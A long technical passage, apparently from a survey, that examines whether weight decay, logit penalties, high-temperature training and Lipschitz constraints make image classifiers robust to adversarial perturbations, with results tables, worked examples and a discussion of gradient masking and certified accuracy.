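| Batch normalisation only | 98.2% | 8.6% |
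| Weight decay only, λ = 0.01 | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 96.2% | 66.2% |

Weight decay added 35 points without batch normalisation and 58 points with it, so it still worked in a partly normalised network. However, the combination was 22 points below weight decay alone. Galloway and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to the layers without normalisation, where weight decay can still rescale the loss. A ResNet has far fewer such layers relative to its depth. It is a plausible guess that batch normalisation is why weight decay does so little in deep networks, but no experiment here varies weight decay in a deep network with and without normalisation.

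The same experiment also varied image size, which could also explain why results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ. Without weight decay, enlarging the images from 28 to 84 pixels across lowered the unnormalised network's robust accuracy from 66.7% to 47.6%. With weight decay, and λ chosen for each size, its robust accuracy was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels, so enlarging the images doesn't necessarily make a network more vulnerable.

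### Penalising the logits directly

If weight decay no longer limits the size of the logits, a penalty on the logits themselves should limit it instead. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, came across this idea by accident while training networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. As a control, they paired random clean images instead, and this "clean logit pairing" also seemed to make the networks robust. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the norm of the logits, which they called logit squeezing.

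A LeNet trained with logit squeezing and random Gaussian noise on the images had 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The paper's version of adversarial training reached 93.2% but took far more computation. Training with noise alone gave about 25%.

Label smoothing limits the logits in another way. With ten classes and softened targets of 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. With ordinary targets, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal.

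Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, worked out why smaller logits might matter. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_k that of another class. If the network were linear near x, the smallest L∞ perturbation that could make class k win would be

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁.

The numerator of the ratio is the logit gap, and the denominator is the gradient gap, the rate at which an attacker can close the logit gap. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Training therefore improves robustness only if it shrinks the gradient gap by a larger factor than the logit gap. Adversarial training did this by making the logits smaller and the gradients smaller still. Small logits could be a side effect of robustness rather than a cause of it.

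Without noise, penalising the logits gave no robustness on MNIST. Networks trained with label smoothing classified over 99% of clean images correctly but 0% under a 40-step PGD attack, whatever the amount of smoothing. Smoothing had shrunk the gradient gap, but it had also shrunk the logit gap. A squeezed network without noise also scored 0% under attack, although it had not trained properly and classified only 64% of clean images correctly. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy under attack to 79% for squeezing and 84% for smoothing. Noise alone gave at most 14% against the same attack.

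Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the penalties flatten the network only at the training images, and that noise extends the flat region to the points around them. This explanation is about the shape of the function near the data, and the logit scale is only one part of that shape.

On CIFAR-10, the combination beat adversarial training against 20-step PGD but not against 1,000-step PGD. At 8/255, a 28-layer WideResNet with strong squeezing and noise kept 52.3% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.9%, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that it was then the less robust of the two. They plotted the loss around eight images and saw no sign of a rough surface that could trap an attack.

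Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found such surfaces in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained their own networks with Gaussian noise and either clean logit pairing or logit squeezing. When they plotted the loss around test images, they saw many local peaks. PGD climbs to the nearest peak and stops there, even if a slightly different starting point would lead to an adversarial example. They therefore searched over step sizes, allowed more steps and restarted the attack from many random points.

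| Network | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same, with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST, with 10,000 restarts per image, and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with 100 restarts per image. Under default PGD, the squeezed CIFAR-10 network looked much more robust than the adversarially trained one. Under the strongest attack it was less robust, because most of its apparent robustness was gradient masking.

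Shafahi and colleagues used larger networks and stronger squeezing on CIFAR-10 than Mosbach and colleagues did, so the later results don't directly refute theirs. But Shafahi and colleagues report restarting the attack only nine times, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and the MNIST results show that an attack can need thousands of restarts. The 40.9% accuracy they report is therefore an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy, which may be far lower.

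*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) compares logit size with robustness more directly. Kanai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of squeezing and smoothing and attacked them with 100-step PGD at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was almost zero whenever the average logit norm exceeded about seven. Below that, some networks still classified a measurable share of images correctly.

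Kanai and colleagues also passed the logits through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and multiplied the result by a constant. This guarantees small logits, but the networks were still vulnerable when the values going into tanh were large. Minimising the cross-entropy drives those values towards infinity, just as it does with ordinary logits. The network stays as steep as before, and tanh only compresses its output. Kanai and colleagues conclude that simply rescaling the logits doesn't help. The networks that did better also had small values before the final function, but because gradient masking is common with these methods, we can't tell from accuracy under PGD how much of that improvement was real.

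### Training at a high temperature

Raising the temperature during training is perhaps the most direct way to follow Tanay and Griffin's suggestion. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at eight temperatures between 0.1 and 100. They set the temperature to 1 for testing and for the attacks, which had an L∞ budget of 8/255.

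| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

At τ = 50, PGD seems to lower the network's accuracy by only 2 points, far less than for any adversarially trained network at this budget. With the same budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduces accuracy to 36.1%. This lower figure is the relevant one, and the gap between it and the accuracy under PGD shows how badly PGD failed.

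A saturated softmax could explain the failure. PGD follows the input gradient of the cross-entropy, which at τ = 1 is

Σ p_k (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and p_k is the probability of class k. If every p_k is zero, so is the gradient. Suppose a network trained at τ = 1 has a typical gap of 8 between the correct logit and the others. To be equally confident at τ = 50, it needs a gap of 400. If the attack then sets τ back to 1, each p_k is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probabilities to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

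The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner objective doesn't contain the probabilities, so it survives saturation.

This account also fits the sudden jump in the table, where accuracy under PGD rises from 0.6% at τ = 10 to 91.1% at τ = 30. The rounding starts at a gap of about 104. If, for illustration, the gap were 8 at τ = 1, it would be 80 for a network trained at τ = 10 and 240 for one trained at τ = 30. Xuan and colleagues also found that PGD hardly changed the logits of networks trained at high temperatures, as one would expect if the attack barely moved the images in a harmful direction.

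They interpret the results differently, arguing that setting τ to 1 for the attack avoids weakening its gradients and shows how sensitive the network really is. But for a network trained at τ = 50, this setting causes saturation. Dividing the logits by 50 before the attack would remove the problem without changing any prediction.

Xuan and colleagues also argue that ordinary networks usually have one wrong class that is much more likely than the others, and that PGD in effect moves towards it. High-temperature training makes the distances to the wrong classes more equal, so the gradient pulls towards all of them at once and PGD can't find a good direction. Their measurements do show more equal distances. But PGD's failure would then also be a weakness of the attack, since an attacker can choose one wrong class as the target. They acknowledge that their networks are not robust to targeted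 attacks.

They add that two components of AutoAttack, FAB and the version of PGD that maximises a ratio of logit differences, also target a selected class, and they don't count these as untargeted attacks. They report no AutoAttack results for their networks. The ratio doesn't depend on the logit scale, so this version of PGD would be a particularly good test of the saturation account.

Even 36.1% is probably too high, because the Carlini-Wagner attack, as Xuan and colleagues ran it, misses many adversarial examples. It left the network trained at τ = 1 with 19.2% accuracy, although PGD had reduced that network's accuracy to 0%. The true robust accuracy at τ = 50 is between 0% and 36.1%, so the experiment doesn't establish any benefit.

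Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, has a similar mismatch. It trains a network at a high temperature to reproduce another network's probabilities, then sets the temperature back to 1 at test time. The logits are then so large that the softmax saturates and simple gradient attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner broke this defence with attacks based on the logits.

Gradient masking can therefore arise when logits are very large, because the gradient disappears, or when a penalty keeps them small, because the gradient can lead the attack to a local maximum. In both cases, changing the logit scale can greatly change accuracy under PGD without a comparable change in input margins.

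High temperatures may have some real use in adversarial training. Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial images, and applied the temperature only to the clean part of the loss. As τ rose from 1 to 70, accuracy under 20-step PGD increased from 42.6% to 49.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. Saturation is less likely here because the adversarial part of the loss still used τ = 1, which discourages very large logits. But a higher temperature also reduces the gradient of the clean part, and the gain may come from the extra weight this gives to the adversarial images. Xuan and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

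### How logit penalties differ from weight decay

Even in a linear classifier, a penalty on the logits doesn't do the same thing as weight decay. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, studied a two-class model with score z = w · x, where they flip the sign of x for one class so that a positive z is always correct. The loss for each example is

(1 − α) · ln(1 + e^(−z)) + α · f(z),

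where α sets the strength of the penalty and f is a convex function that treats z and −z alike. Logit squeezing with f(z) = z² is one case, and label smoothing is another.

This loss has its minimum at a finite score z*. With f(z) = z² and α = 0.1, z* is about 1.1, so an example with a score of 3 is too far from the boundary, and training lowers its score. Under weight decay, a higher score would still reduce the loss on every example, and the only limit is on ‖w‖, which all examples share.

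The best w under a logit penalty is the one that gathers all the scores as tightly as possible around z*. For Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues proved that this w points in the direction

Σ⁻¹μ,

where μ is the mean of the sign-flipped examples and Σ is their covariance. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less. With very strong weight decay, w points along μ itself, as in the nearest centroid classifier.

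The two directions can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose the data have two features, one with a mean and standard deviation of 1 and the other with a mean and standard deviation of 0.02. The features are equally informative, but Fisher's direction is (1, 50), which points almost entirely along the second. It classifies 92% of examples correctly, against 84% for the direction of μ, but the mean distance from the examples to its boundary is only 0.04, against 1 for the direction of μ.

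Fisher's direction therefore tilts towards low-variance directions, the same tilt that made Tanay and Griffin's weakly regularised classifiers easy to fool. Beck and colleagues were studying accuracy on new data, for which this direction is often a good choice, but it gives poor protection against an attacker who can change both features by the same amount.

As λ increases, weight decay gradually moves a linear classifier from one boundary to another. With a logit penalty, however, the direction of w changed abruptly in experiments by Beck and colleagues as soon as the penalty's strength α rose above zero. The direction then stayed nearly constant, while ‖w‖ kept changing with α. The closer the data were to Gaussian, the less the direction varied after the initial change. Over most of the range of α, a stronger logit penalty thus made the scores smaller but left the boundary almost where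 it was.

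## Why small layer weights do not guarantee low sensitivity to the input

Limiting the logits has not reliably made deep networks robust, but weight decay might still help more directly. A layer with small weights amplifies changes in its input less, so a network of such layers should respond less to a small change in the image.

To make this precise, take a ReLU network without normalisation, with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that W can stretch any input. Let K be the network's global Lipschitz constant and K_x its local one, over a ball around an image x. Then

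K_x ≤ K ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂.

Let the score gap be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the network classifies x correctly, then

input margin ≥ score gap / (√2 · K_x),

provided the ball is at least that large. The √2 is there because a perturbation can lower one logit and raise another at the same time. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the version with K in place of K_x. If K is known, running the network once on x gives a distance within which no adversarial example exists.

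As Szegedy and colleagues stressed, such bounds set only an upper limit on sensitivity, so large layer norms don't show that the input margin is narrow. Weight decay can therefore shrink the norms without changing the margin.

### The norm that weight decay penalises

Weight decay doesn't act on the spectral norm specifically. It penalises the square of the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, which is the sum of the squared weights. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are these amounts. The spectral norm is σ₁ alone, while

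‖W‖_F² = σ₁² + σ₂² + ….

Two layers with the same penalty can have very different spectral norms. A 100 × 100 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1. A matrix of the same size whose only non-zero singular value is 10 also has a Frobenius norm of 10, but its spectral norm is 10. Over ten layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1 for the identity matrices and ten billion for the other matrices.

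*Parseval Networks* (Cisse et al., 2017) plots the singular values of the weight matrices in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. Without weight decay, the values were widely spread. Weight decay made the spectrum sparse, especially in the later layers, so those layers stretched their inputs mostly in a few directions. Shrinking the many small singular values lowers the weight decay penalty but does not change the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value.

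In a convolutional layer, the penalty can understate how much the layer stretches its input, because it counts each filter weight once although the layer uses that weight at every position. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with all nine weights equal to 1 has a Frobenius norm of 3, but it multiplies every pixel value in a uniform image by 9, except at the edges.

### Why the product overestimates sensitivity

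Even exact spectral norms can say little about the whole network. Take two layers with the matrices

W₁ = [10, 0; 0, 0.1] and W₂ = [0.1, 0; 0, 10],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both have a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the first layer magnifies one input tenfold and the second shrinks it tenfold, while the other input goes through the reverse. W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant is still 1 with ReLU units between the layers. Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of 10²⁰, and their Lipschitz constant is still 1.

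Weight decay would improve the bound here without improving robustness. Since max(0, 10z) = 10 · max(0, z), moving a factor of ten from one layer of a ReLU network to the next does not change the output. Evening out the weights this way turns both matrices into the identity. The sum of the squared weights falls from 200.02 to 4 and the product bound from 100 to 1, but the network computes the same function, with the same input margins.

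The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's maximum stretch only if the output that each layer stretches most points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Otherwise the product is too large, and the error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose that every layer is wide and linear, with independent random weights scaled to preserve the length of a typical input. Each layer then has a spectral norm of about 2. For ten layers, the product is 1,024, but the combined matrix stretches its input by at most about 5.3. For 30 layers, the product is about a billion, but the maximum stretch is about 9.

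Training can align the layers, and in the deep linear classifier with the smallest possible weights they align perfectly, so the product of their norms equals ‖w‖. A non-linear network that separates many classes generally has to use several directions, and different images activate different units, so no single alignment works for every image.

### Robust networks with large norms

Liang and Huang proved two propositions that undermine the argument that large norms lead to poor robustness. The first is that all layers of a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms while the network's global Lipschitz constant is 0. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and two hidden units, both equal to max(0, cx). If the output weights are c and −c, the output is zero for every x, however large c is. Liang and Huang acknowledge that the network in their proof is very simple. The proof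 establishes that this kind of cancellation is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

Their second proposition concerns the step from the global constant to robustness. It states that a network can have a robust accuracy of 100% and a global Lipschitz constant larger than any number one chooses. It needs two assumptions:

- Any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the ε-balls around them don't overlap.
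- The activation function is continuous and not a straight line, and at some point it has a continuous, non-zero derivative. ReLU qualifies.

The separation assumption is plausible for images. Liang and Huang argue that it must hold whenever ε is too small to change the label a person would give. They also cite measurements showing that CIFAR-10's training and test images are separated by much more than the usual values of ε require.

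A one-dimensional example shows why the global constant can be misleading. One class lies at x ≤ −1 and the other at x ≥ 1, and the score is 1000x, cut off at −1 and 1. The global constant is 1,000, which guarantees an input margin of only 0.001 for any point in either class. But the true margin is at least 1, because the score changes sign at x = 0. The score rises only between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001, where there are no data, so it is constant within 0.5 of any data point.

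The proposition guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that gradient descent would find one, with or without weight decay. It is consistent with the large layer norms of adversarially trained networks, because those networks only have to be flat near the data.

The local constant can also be misleading. It measures the steepest change in any direction, and the steepest direction may raise the correct class's score or only affect classes with much lower scores.

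### Small constants and small score gaps

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the score gap may also be small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that dividing the logits of any classifier with Lipschitz constant K by K reduces the constant to 1, but this also divides the score gap by K.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image to illustrate the role of the score gap. A standard 56-layer ResNet has a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a guaranteed margin of about 0.24, which implies a gap of about 0.34 by the formula above. This gap is a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but the network withstands perturbations more than three times as long.

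Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a small Lipschitz constant may be "certifiable but useless" if training ignores the score gap. Researchers therefore use losses that penalise gaps smaller than √2 · K · ε, or that subtract an offset from the correct class's logit before the softmax. Some also raise the temperature, which helps at larger perturbation sizes but lowers clean accuracy. With a fixed Lipschitz constant, training can't cancel the higher temperature by enlarging the weights, so the temperature still affects the score gaps after training.

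### Orthogonal layers and GroupSort

The objections so far apply to loose bounds and indirect penalties. Other research builds networks whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs, and tries to keep the product bound close to the network's actual sensitivity.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced, push every singular value towards 1. After each ordinary training step, the weights of each hidden layer receive a second update,

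W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which changes each singular value from σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. Values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow (as long as β is small), whereas weight decay multiplies all of them by the same factor below 1. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal if it is square, and it preserves the length of every input.

A standard shortcut connection adds a block's input to its output, so even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and the bound can double at every block. Parseval networks replace this sum with a weighted average of the input and output.

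Cisse and colleagues compared Parseval networks with ordinary 28-layer WideResNets, which had weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, batch normalisation and dropout. Under FGSM perturbations with a norm about 1% of the image's, the Parseval version raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. In smaller fully connected networks, Parseval training consistently beat weight decay on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

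FGSM is a single-step attack, so these figures may overstate robustness. The method makes only one small correction per update, which keeps the layers close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly enforce the limit.

ReLU networks with exactly orthogonal layers have another problem. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but each of the two layers then has a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves the slope.

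Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved a general limitation in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018). If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, and every unit applies ReLU or another non-decreasing function with slope at most 1, then a network with one output can have a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. ReLU blocks the gradient of any unit with a negative input, so a non-linear ReLU network under these constraints must have a slope below 1 for some inputs.

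GroupSort, an alternative activation function, divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting puts the larger one first. The last layer takes the difference and divides it by √2, which gives exactly |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1.

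Anil and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, using networks with orthogonal layers and an overall slope limit of 10. The GroupSort network's slope came close to the limit, but the ReLU network's reached only about 8. Tighter limits also forced ReLU units to stay active more of the time. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active for every training image, so they contributed no non-linearity. A low limit on the norms can therefore make a ReLU network more linear, but this uses up part of the network's capacity.

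However, ReLU isn't always a disadvantage. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks with suitable shortcuts can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Certified accuracy in deep networks

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed margin of at least ε. It can't exceed robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can't lower it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reported the results below for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including BRONet, a 2025 design. The perturbation budgets are in the L2 norm.

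| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, larger LipNeXt with generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

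LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal during training by moving them along the set of orthogonal matrices. It replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which, like orthogonal matrices, preserve length. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged.

Lee and Chandrakasan's 28-layer network with heavy weight decay had a robust accuracy below 0.1% at an L2 budget of 0.5. By contrast, the best constrained network has a guarantee for more than half of the test images at the largest budget in the table, which is slightly smaller at 108/255 (about 0.42).

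Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes at a fixed width and certified it at an L2 budget of 1. Certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.8% with 128. The deeper networks also had more parameters, but when the total was held at a billion, certified accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 30.0% for depths from 8 to 128. Controlling norms can therefore work in deep non-linear networks if the bound is tight, the layers preserve gradients and the loss penalises score gaps that are too small.

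Bounding a network's sensitivity to its input lowers its clean accuracy. Without generated images, LipNeXt reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10, about ten points below the ordinary WideResNet that Cisse and colleagues trained. On the full ImageNet dataset, the largest model had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a budget of 1 had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

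Liang and Huang attribute such losses to the limited expressive power of networks with small Lipschitz constants. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches −4. The function falls by 1 over this interval. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change by at most 0.5 over the same interval, so its error must be at least 0.25 somewhere.

This example is less relevant to classification, where only the order of the scores matters. If two classes are more than 2ε apart, half the difference between a point's distances to the two classes is a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This score gives every data point a margin of at least ε. So a suitable function exists, but a network still has to learn it from a limited number of images.

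Learning a function with a small Lipschitz constant may take a very large network. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about fitting noisy training data with a function whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded. For certain data distributions, this takes more parameters than the number of training examples times the number of input dimensions, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. That figure is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but the LipNeXt models in the table exceed it, with 256 or 512 million parameters. Brau and colleagues also report that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

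The certificates apply to small L2 perturbations. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 norm about four times the largest budget in the table, which may explain why the orthogonal BCOP network that Liang and Huang tested did so poorly under L∞ attacks of that size.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the code of one well-known method. They point out that a common algorithm for the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and overstates the guaranteed margin.

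### Weight decay and hard limits in transformers

Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with hard limits on the layers. Their spectral cap reduces singular values above a chosen maximum and leaves smaller ones almost unchanged. They trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on Shakespeare's text.

The effect of weight decay depended on the optimiser. Muon is a recent optimiser whose updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. With weight decay λ, a layer's spectral norm s can grow only until

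s = (1 − λη)s + η,

which gives s = 1/λ. Weight decay then acts as a strict limit on the spectral norm. AdamW gives no such guarantee, because its updates can have a large spectral norm. At the same loss, networks trained with Muon and weight decay had lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained with AdamW and weight decay.

Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two of the CIFAR-10 networks, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with AdamW and weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of about 7,619, while the one trained with Muon and a spectral cap had a bound of 15.2. The capped network's accuracy fell more slowly as the L2 perturbations grew. It was also less confident on clean images, so the 500-fold difference in the bounds doesn't mean that its input margins were 500 times wider. Because the networks also used different optimisers, it is harder to attribute the slower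 fall in accuracy to the cap alone.

Limiting the sensitivity of a large transformer was much harder. Standard attention, which combines information from different words, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled attention, replaced the shortcuts with weighted averages and removed the normalisation layers. With every layer's norm capped at 1, a transformer with 145 million parameters had a Lipschitz bound of 10. But it predicted 21.2% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model.

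With the cap raised to 16 and about four times as much training text, the model closed the gap in accuracy, but its Lipschitz bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Its largest observed activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. The network operated far from the worst case the bound describes, so the bound gives no useful guarantee even though every layer obeys a strict limit.

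## Why the smallest weights can give a less robust boundary

Many different sets of weights fit the same training data, and preferring small weights favours some boundaries over others. For a linear classifier on separable data, the smallest weights give the hard-margin separator, which has the widest input margin. Adding a single layer of ReLU units means this is no longer guaranteed, and the smallest weights can put the boundary much closer to the data than necessary.

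### The smallest weights that fit the data

Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of a two-class network with score s(x; θ), and let the labels yᵢ be +1 or −1. The smallest weights that fit the data solve the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · s(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

In a homogeneous network, multiplying θ by a multiplies every score by a^L, so any θ that classifies the training set correctly can be rescaled until its lowest correct-class score is exactly 1. Solving the problem is therefore the same as maximising the parameter-space margin,

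minᵢ yᵢ · s(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖^L.

For a linear classifier without a bias, L is 1 and this ratio is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. For a network with a hidden layer, the ratio still measures the lowest score relative to the size of the weights, but it is no longer a distance in input space.

As the weight decay strength λ approaches zero, the direction of the weights that minimise the penalised loss converges to the one with the largest parameter-space margin. Wei and colleagues proved this in 2019, and Lyu and Li (2019) cite the proof in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

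Lyu and Li proved that training without any penalty leads to the same optimisation problem. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a homogeneous network with the logistic or cross-entropy loss. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never decreases. Any direction the weights settle into is the direction of a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of the problem above.

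In a problem with constraints, a KKT point is the equivalent of a point with zero gradient. At a KKT point, θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training scores, and only examples with a score of exactly 1 contribute. The best solution is always a KKT point. In a linear model the converse also holds, but a deep network can have KKT points that are not the best solution. The theorem's version for gradient descent with finite steps also requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU.

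Training for a long time without weight decay is therefore also biased towards small weights. Very weak weight decay leads to the same problem, so we shouldn't expect a large difference in robustness between the two.

### Three thousand orthogonal points

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that favouring the smallest weights can conflict with robustness. The conflict is easy to see with m = 3,000 training points in d = 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, all of length √d = 100 and at right angles to each other. Any two points are about 141 apart, so no classifier can keep every point more than about 71 from the boundary.

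A two-layer network can come fairly close to this limit by using a separate hidden unit for each example. Unit j contributes

yⱼ · max(0, (2/d) xⱼ·x − 1)

to the score. At its own example, xⱼ·x equals d and the unit outputs 1. At every other example, xⱼ·x is zero, so the value inside the ReLU is −1 and the unit is off. All 3,000 examples therefore have a correct-class score of exactly 1. The input weights of each unit have length 2/√d = 0.02, so a perturbation has to be at least 50 long to turn a unit on or off. No shorter perturbation can change a prediction.

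These weights are large. Each unit has a squared output weight of 1, a squared bias of 1 and squared input weights that add up to 0.0004. The total for 3,000 units is

3,000 × 2.0004 ≈ 6,001.

If the penalty leaves out the biases, the network can move some of the scale from the output weights to the input weights without changing its output. The smallest penalty this allows is twice the product of the two lengths, or 2 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.04 per unit and 120 in total.

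Removing the biases and halving the input weights gives units of the form max(0, xⱼ·x/d). Every example still has a score of 1, and the total falls to 3,000 × 2 × 0.01 = 60. But now every unit is exactly at its threshold for all the examples except its own. If a positive example moves a distance t equally towards all 1,500 negative examples, their units switch on together and lower the score by

1,500 × 0.01 × t/√1,500 = 0.387t.

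The score reaches zero at t = 2.58.

Merging the units in each class makes the weights smaller still. Let w₊ be the sum of the positive examples divided by d, and w₋ the same for the negative ones. The score

max(0, w₊·x) − max(0, w₋·x)

is again 1 or −1 at every example. Each vector has length √(m/2d) = 0.387, because the length of a sum of n perpendicular vectors of equal length grows only as √n. After balancing the layers, the squared norm of the whole network is

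4√(m/2d) = 1.55.

An attacker can now lower one unit and raise the other in the same move. Along the direction of w₊ − w₋ the score changes at a rate of √(m/d) = 0.548 per unit of distance, so a positive example reaches the boundary after

√(d/m) = 1.83.

Moving only towards the other class takes √(2d/m) = 2.58.

| Network | Squared norm of the weights | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with biases | 6,001 (120 if the penalty leaves out biases) | at least 50 |
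| One unit per example, no biases | 60 | 2.58 |
| Two shared units, no biases | 1.55 | 1.83 |

The two-unit network is a KKT point among networks without biases. Adding biases and penalising them like the other weights gives a similar KKT point with a squared norm of 1.46 and the same input margin of 1.83.

The hard-margin linear separator also has an input margin of exactly 1.83 on these points. The smallest weights therefore make the network as robust as the best linear classifier, but the first network in the table has an input margin at least 27 times wider. More weight decay wouldn't help the two-unit network, because it would only lower the scores.

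### Every KKT point is vulnerable

Vardi and colleagues proved two general theorems about two-layer ReLU networks, both for m training points of length √d. The first shows that a robust network exists. It assumes that |xᵢ·xⱼ| ≤ c·d for every pair of points, with some constant c below 1. A network with at least m hidden units can then give every example a correct-class score of at least 1, and changing any of its predictions takes a perturbation longer than

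(1 − c)√d / 4.

For the 3,000 orthogonal points this guarantees a distance of about 25, half of what the direct calculation gives.

The second theorem covers every KKT point, whatever the number of hidden units. Let p be the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| over all pairs, and let r be the share of examples in the smaller class. The theorem assumes that r is above zero and that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

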